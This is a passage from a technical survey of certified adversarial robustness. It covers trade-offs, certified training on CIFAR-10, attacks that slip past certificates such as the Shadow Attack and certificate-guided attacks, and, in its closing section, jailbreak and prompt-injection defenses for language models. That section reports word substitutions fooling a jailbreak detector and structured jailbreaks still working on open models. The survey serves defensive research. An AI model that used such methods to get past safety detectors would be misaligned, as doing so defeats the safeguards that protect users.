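In the stripes example, accuracy and robustness conflict because inputs of different classes touch. If photographs of cats and dogs were similarly close together, no training method could avoid the conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked how close images of different classes are by finding the nearest training image of another class for every training image in four data sets.

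| | Usual attack radius (L-infinity) | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every data set, the distance is more than twice the usual attack radius, so an attacker can't turn two images from different classes into the same image.

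Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and it chooses the class with the lowest score. For an unaltered input, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so it can't give another class a lower score than the correct one. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius.

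The proof assumes that we know every possible image in each class. A classifier built the same way from only a training set can misclassify new images, as can the function in Huster and colleagues' proof. The measured distances also apply only to images in the data sets, although the test images were just as far from training images of other classes.

The training results fit this distinction between what is possible and what a network learns from examples. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.8 percent of its training images, and about 93 percent under a ten-step gradient attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5 and 43.5 percent. The network was therefore both accurate and robust to that attack on its training images, and the trade-off appeared on new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to help a network generalize,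 reduced the problem a little. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 percent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

### What rescaling a network does and doesn't prove

Béthune and colleagues argue that limiting a network's slope does not restrict which decision boundaries it can draw, so Lipschitz networks need not be less accurate, though many researchers have assumed they are. Every ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing all its outputs by L gives a network with a constant of 1, and every answer stays the same because the largest output is still the largest. The two networks therefore have the same decision boundary, clean accuracy and minimal adversarial distances.

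A Lipschitz network can still learn an extremely complicated decision boundary. Researchers trained one to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, which require such a boundary.

But rescaling doesn't improve the certificate. The earlier example network, with a margin of 6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, had a certified radius of 1.41. Dividing its outputs by 3 gives a margin of 2 and a constant of 1, so the radius is 2/√2, which is still 1.41. If an ordinary network has an adversarial example very close to every image, so does its rescaled version. The argument therefore shows that a Lipschitz limit alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that an accurate network can have large certified radii.

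A second result by Béthune and colleagues concerns the radius. It uses the distance to the decision boundary as the score, which makes a Lipschitz certificate exact. For the most accurate classifier possible, this distance function gives the largest radii available without losing accuracy. In the four-point example, neighbouring points of different classes are 1 apart, so a classifier can give every point a radius of 0.5 without making a mistake, but no classifier can give them all a larger radius and still classify them all correctly. The usual attack radii for images are well below that limit. But nobody knows the most accurate classifier, so its distance function has to be learned from examples.

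### The cost in training data

Prach and Lampert prove that learning such a function can take far more examples than learning an accurate classifier. Their artificial inputs have many large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. A secret rule labels every combination of the large features "yes" or "no", and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label.

An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the tiny feature is enough to determine the label. A robust classifier also exists, since the secret rule depends only on features too large for the attacker to change. But the attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust learner needs the secret rule, and the training set gives no information about the rule's output for combinations of features it doesn't contain.

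For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction needs only 22 large features and the tiny one. The large features have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2 percent of them. A learner that remembers every combination in the training set can still only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6 percent.

Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always solves the problem, but the amount in their theorem is enormous. If a classifier with an L-infinity radius of δ exists for d input values between 0 and 1, about 37 × (1/δ)^d examples are enough to reach 99 percent robust accuracy at half that radius, with 1/δ rounded up. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and a radius of 0.106 follows from Yang and colleagues' measurements, so the formula gives about 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. Photographs fill only a tiny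 part of the input space, so the number actually needed must be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

CIFAR-10 shares some properties with the artificial example. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along each. When they removed the 512 strongest patterns, only about 2 percent of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified about 85 percent of test images correctly. That network relied on details faint enough for a small perturbation to erase. The 16 strongest patterns hold 72 percent of the variation, but a network that used only those classified 43 percent of images correctly.

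They then kept the 16 strongest patterns and all the faint ones, and removed those in between. An ordinary network still reached 86 percent accuracy, but certified accuracy was only 35 percent. Ordinary classifiers therefore get much of their accuracy from features that a robust classifier can't use.

On real images, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. At that rate, it would take more than six doublings, or about four million images, to go from 61.7 percent to the 93.2 percent that the same architecture reaches without a certificate. It would probably take more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Longer training on the same images helped much less.

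Model size doesn't currently seem to be the obstacle, although some theorists argue that robust classifiers have to be much larger than accurate ones. Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz networks could already fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with certificates, in one case even for an L2 radius of 1, but they failed on test images. Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once there is much more training data.

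Accuracy and robustness therefore don't have to conflict on these data sets at the usual radii. The loss of accuracy seems to come from training on too few examples and, in certified training, from the loose relaxations that networks have to satisfy.

### Certified training on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Two recent methods give up less accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma trains the student's internal features to resemble the teacher's. Melis and colleagues train the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both add a training loss computed from interval bounds so that a verifier can certify the student. The table shows results for L-infinity perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, with De Palma's teachers for comparison.

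| | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 2/255, De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Radius 2/255, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Radius 2/255, teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Radius 8/255, De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Radius 8/255, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Radius 8/255, teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

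De Palma tried to certify the teachers only on the first 500 test images, because verifying such networks takes so much computation.

At the larger radius, the verifier certifies nearly every image on which the students withstand attack, leaving only about one image in a hundred undecided, so a tighter bound would hardly help these networks. They misclassify about 45 percent of clean images, compared with 22 percent for the teacher. At the smaller radius, the students trail the teacher by only 3 to 5 points under attack and 7 to 9 points on clean images.

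The published figures don't clearly favour either method, since De Palma's has higher clean accuracy and Melis and colleagues' has higher certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and verifier, theirs certified 65.2 percent at 2/255 and De Palma's 59.8 percent. But they used the settings they had chosen for their own method, and they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

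At 8/255, SortNet, a non-ReLU network whose design keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1, does better than either. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, it has 54.8 percent clean accuracy and 40.4 percent certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is within two points of the adversarially trained teachers' accuracy under attack, so at this radius a network with a proof gives up very little robust accuracy compared with a teacher of this size. Its clean accuracy is still more than 20 points lower than that of De Palma's teacher.

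Larger networks without certificates score even higher. In 2019, a wide network trained with TRADES had 84.9 percent clean accuracy and 56.4 percent accuracy under a 1,000-step gradient attack at almost the same radius, although stronger attacks might lower the robust accuracy.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the student model of Melis and colleagues has 98.9 percent clean and 94.0 percent certified accuracy, and it withstands attacks slightly better than its teacher. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reaches 28.6 percent clean and 14.1 percent certified accuracy at a radius of only 1/255, while the teacher has 40.3 percent clean accuracy. The ABS classifier also had difficulty when its designers moved from digits to CIFAR-10.

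### A hybrid method with a doubtful certificate

For L2 perturbations, Dhar and colleagues report that their method, HyCAS, gives a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than ordinary smoothing. HyCAS adds noise inside the network as well as to the input, and limits how much each layer can amplify a change. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
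|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 75.3% | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 23.2% | 9.3% | 0% |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.25 | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 54.8% | 36.8% | 23.4% | 12.5% |

Doubling the noise lowers HyCAS's accuracy at radius 0 by about five points, half the drop for ordinary smoothing. Dhar and colleagues also report that HyCAS withstands strong L-infinity attacks better than earlier defenses, by up to about 3.1 percent on a set of skin images. The largest gain in certified accuracy, about 7.3 percent, was on chest X-rays. They say in one place that these gains come with no loss in clean accuracy and in another that the loss is modest.

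The certified figures depend on a questionable step. Each HyCAS block adds a noisy version of its output to the output itself, so it can at most double the distance between two inputs. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a stack of these blocks also at most doubles distances. That isn't true in general, because the blocks' limits multiply. Ten blocks could increase a distance by a factor of 1,024. The network may increase distances much less in practice, but a certificate needs a proven limit. If the limit of 2 is wrong, the radii calculated from it may be far too large.

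The smoothing formula can't justify the whole curve either. Certifying a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25 would take about 10¹⁶ noisy samples per image, so the 8.5 percent in the table presumably comes from the Lipschitz argument.

The comparison with ordinary smoothing may also be too favourable to HyCAS. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the study lists certified accuracies of 0 and 36.8 percent for it at the two noise levels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 percent with ordinary smoothing in 2019, which is much closer to the 55.6 percent listed for HyCAS.

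A label-only attack on the finished HyCAS network, with perturbations measured in L2, would be a useful check on these radii. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks can't replace it.

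## Attacks that a valid bound does not cover

A classifier can be easy to attack even when its certified radius is correct and close to the minimal adversarial distance. The certificate only covers changes up to a given size in one norm, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

### Converting a radius to another norm

For a perturbation δ of an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

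For a given L-infinity size, a change has the greatest L2 length when every value changes by that full amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. An L-infinity change of 8/255, a common size in attack tests, can therefore have an L2 length as large as 8/255 × 55.4, or about 1.74. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees a stable answer only for L-infinity changes up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

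The L2 certificate misses typical changes, not just extreme ones. If every value changes by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the L2 length of the total change is typically about 1.0, twice the certified radius. Covering all changes of this kind would require an L2 radius of 1.74. Even at a radius of 1.5, the ordinary smoothing that Dhar and colleagues tested with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of only 9.3 percent.

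For larger images, the same L2 radius covers only smaller L-infinity changes. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes up to only 0.33/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

An L-infinity certificate guarantees little against L2 attacks. A certified L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 0.03, guarantees stability only for L2 changes of up to 8/255, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single input value. This can matter in practice, as with the Madry model, which resisted L-infinity attacks but was barely better than an ordinary network against L2 attacks.

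*Position*, the 2025 critique of certified defenses, gives the general rule for converting a radius between norms. A radius r in the Lp norm also covers Lq changes up to r if q is smaller than p, and up to r · d^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger. The converted radius is still valid, so the paper goes too far when it says that an attacker can negate any certificate by switching norms. But a radius 55 times smaller may be of no use. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compared an L2 certificate with L-infinity attacks, and warns that the certificate does not fully cover them.

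### Changes that are large but look harmless

Some changes are large in every norm even though they make little difference to a person. Moving a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every value by the largest possible amount, but it is still a picture of stripes. Physical attacks can also be large. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 values by up to 1 each, so the change can have an L2 length of up to 8.7.

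Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes large, inconspicuous changes and also obtains a certificate for the wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. It picks a wrong class c and looks for the δ that minimizes

L(x + δ, c) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s Dissim(δ).

The loss L is small when the classifier confidently gives class c. The other terms penalize changes that people would notice, and the λs are their weights:

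- C(δ) grows with the average change in each colour channel.
- TV(δ), the total variation, grows with the differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth perturbations. It is zero if all pixels change equally, which is why the attack also needs C.
- Dissim(δ) grows if the red, green and blue values change by different amounts. Keeping it small makes pixels lighter or darker without altering their colour.

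Against a smoothed classifier, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. Minimizing L leads the base classifier to assign class c to nearly all the copies, and smoothing converts that large vote share into a large certified radius. The attack found an adversarial example for every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. A version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded for 98.5 percent of images.

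In one example, the classifier mislabeled an altered ImageNet picture and certified the wrong label for an L2 radius of 0.24. The original picture's certified radius was 0.13.

Both certificates can be correct. If they are, the classifier gives one answer everywhere within 0.13 of the original and a different answer everywhere within 0.24 of the altered picture. These regions cannot overlap, so the two pictures must be at least 0.37 apart. An attacker can move a picture that far without any visible change. Raising every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level already moves it by 1.52.

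The table shows the average certified radii that Ghiasi and colleagues measured.

| | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, rejecting images with small radii would tend to reject the unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average at every noise level, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest level. At the other two, the altered images had radii almost 40 percent smaller than the unaltered ones. This may be because the attack tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computing time.

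The Shadow Attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, where the certificate comes from interval bounds. Here the attack minimizes the same loss as certified training, so it searches for images whose wrong label the bounds can certify as stable. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 33 percent of the attacked images received a certified wrong label, while only 28 to 29 percent of unaltered images received a certified correct one. At 2/255, the paper's table implies a success rate of 46 to 50 percent, but the figure in its text is roughly 15 percent.

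### Certificates for wrong answers

Because wrong answers can be certified, *Position* concludes that a certified radius is not always a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, although researchers usually describe it that way. The nearest input with a different answer is an adversarial example only if the current answer is right. Researchers can check this on a test set, where they know the right answers, but an operator who receives a new picture with a certified radius of 0.24 can't. The nearest different answer might be an attack on a clean picture, the right answer for a picture that somebody has already altered, or another wrong answer.

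Attacked inputs do not reliably get smaller radii, even though attacks tend to stop near a decision boundary. *Position* calls the expectation that they will a heuristic without theoretical backing, and the CIFAR-10 rows in the table above contradict it. An attacker who knows about the certificate can keep going past the boundary. *Position* concludes that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator gets.

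It also argues that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to drop other security measures. This is plausible, but the argument is based on how researchers present certificates. The paper calls for studies of what users expect from certificates, so nobody knows how common the misunderstanding is.

### Using certificates to guide an attack

A certificate can even help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the certified radius at every point it visits:

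1. As long as the answer is right, no point within the certified radius can be an adversarial example. The attack therefore steps just beyond that radius, in the direction that most reduces the lead of the top class.
2. Once the answer is wrong, every point within the new certified radius is also wrong. The attack can then move almost that far back towards the original input.

The linear classifier from the earlier sections, with an input at distance 4 from the boundary, shows why this is efficient. Smoothing certifies a linear classifier exactly, so the certified radius is also 4. An attacker who adds 5 percent to it steps 4.2 in the best direction and gets a wrong answer. The certified radius at that point is 0.2, and moving back by 95 percent of it brings the attack distance to 4.01 after two steps.

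On real networks, the certificate is looser and the direction is less certain. The table compares the attack with PGD, a standard gradient attack, on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The last column shows how much the attack distance typically exceeded the certified radius.

| | Success rate | Median L2 distance | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
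| MNIST, PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet, certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

Cullen and colleagues report that, overall, their attack finds the smallest perturbation 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and that its median perturbation is more than 10 percent smaller. On CIFAR-10 at this noise level, it found the smallest perturbation for 87 percent of images and took about a quarter of PGD's time.

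The ImageNet distances are harder to interpret because they cover only successful attacks. The guided attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded, and the boundaries may have been farther away for those images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the two attacks have nearly equal success rates, the median distance fell by 7 to 15 percent across the two noise levels tested.

These attacks do not invalidate a certificate, since every adversarial example lies outside the certified radius. A tester can use the same method to estimate more accurately how loose a bound is. On CIFAR-10, the method lowers the typical gap ratio from 1.72 to 1.56.

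Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators keep certificates secret and release only the predicted class, because anyone who sees the vote shares and knows σ can calculate the radius. However, the attacker in their experiments could also compute gradients of the smoothed model, and someone with that much access can compute the certificates even if the operator doesn't publish them. The experiments therefore show that certificates are useful to an attacker, but not how much damage publishing them does. A better test would give published radii to an attacker who sees only the predicted class, such as one using HopSkipJump, because the radii would be new information to that attacker.

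### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues concede that norm limits describe attackers badly, because real attackers don't keep to them and few can set every pixel value exactly. They still consider norm-based certificates worthwhile, first of all as a minimum requirement. If an invisible change to an image can alter a model's answer, the model relies on details that mean nothing to people, and it isn't fit for security-critical use even if it withstands other attacks.

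Methods for norm limits can also extend to other changes. A rotated image may be far from the original in every norm, but a researcher can describe the rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles. However, nobody can formally define all the images that look the same to a person. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once.

The other main argument for certification is that it ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defense, somebody breaks it, and a new defense follows. A certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

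This protection can extend to inputs that an attacker has already altered. The operator chooses a radius ε, and the system abstains unless it can certify the input it receives for that radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate. If the attacker can't change an input by more than ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version and must get the same answer. The certified region must contain every possible original, so if the attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate must cover deletions.

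This answers part of the objection in *Position*. If an attacker is limited to ε, a certificate does show that the attack has not changed the answer, as *Position* accepts. Mangal and colleagues state their theorem as a proof that the input "is not an adversarial example". That is correct in this sense, but the input may still be altered, and the answer may still be wrong if the classifier also misclassified the original.

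The argument that certification ends the cycle of attacks and defenses does not account for the Shadow Attack. If the operator had set ε to 0.2, the altered picture, with a radius of 0.24, would have passed the check even though the original gets a different answer. The theorem does not apply because the attacker moved the picture by at least 0.37, which is more than ε. Certification therefore ends the cycle only for changes within ε, and only if the certificates are not false for one of the reasons in the section on wrong answers inside the claimed radius.

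Checking every input also creates a new kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to make the system abstain. Mangal and colleagues mention this in a footnote. An attacker who can change an input by up to ε can lower its certified radius by up to ε, so an unaltered input needs a radius of at least 2ε to guarantee that it will still pass the check after an attack. With the ordinary smoothing that Dhar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an operator who sets ε to 0.5 can therefore guarantee a right answer under attack only for the 23.2 percent of images certified at a radius of 1.0. Smoothing is also too slow for many live systems. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz bounds instead, since the operator can calculate the Lipschitz constant in advance.

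The remaining disagreement is about whether anything keeps attackers within ε. A certificate can't, so the operator needs some other reason to believe that attackers will stay within it, such as a physical limit on what they can reach.

### Language models

Choosing a set of changes that is both realistic and possible to certify is even harder for text. Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for words, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes smoothing by random ablation, which removes parts of the prompt. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a small linear text classifier against changes to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The method certified 59 percent of correctly classified comments for changes of up to 0.0001 per number,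 but a typical typo changes an embedding by more than that. The proof doesn't cover Thapliyal's larger detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A gradient attack on the embeddings failed to fool this detector, but replacing individual words fooled it for 28 of 30 direct harmful requests, and for all 30 when the attacker could use gradients. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a bound for rewordings within a fixed text distance. If unaltered inputs never lead to a harmful output, the success rate of such attacks can't exceed the share of inputs for which some permitted rewording changes the model's decision. Maloyan notes that the bound doesn't apply to jailbreaks or to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads,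 because these go beyond the permitted distance. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee against jailbreaks, but any guarantee of a stable answer has to limit the attacker's text, since a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would be useless. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that structured jailbreak prompts still worked on several open models, and that defenses added around the model were less effective against long, complex prompts than against simple ones.
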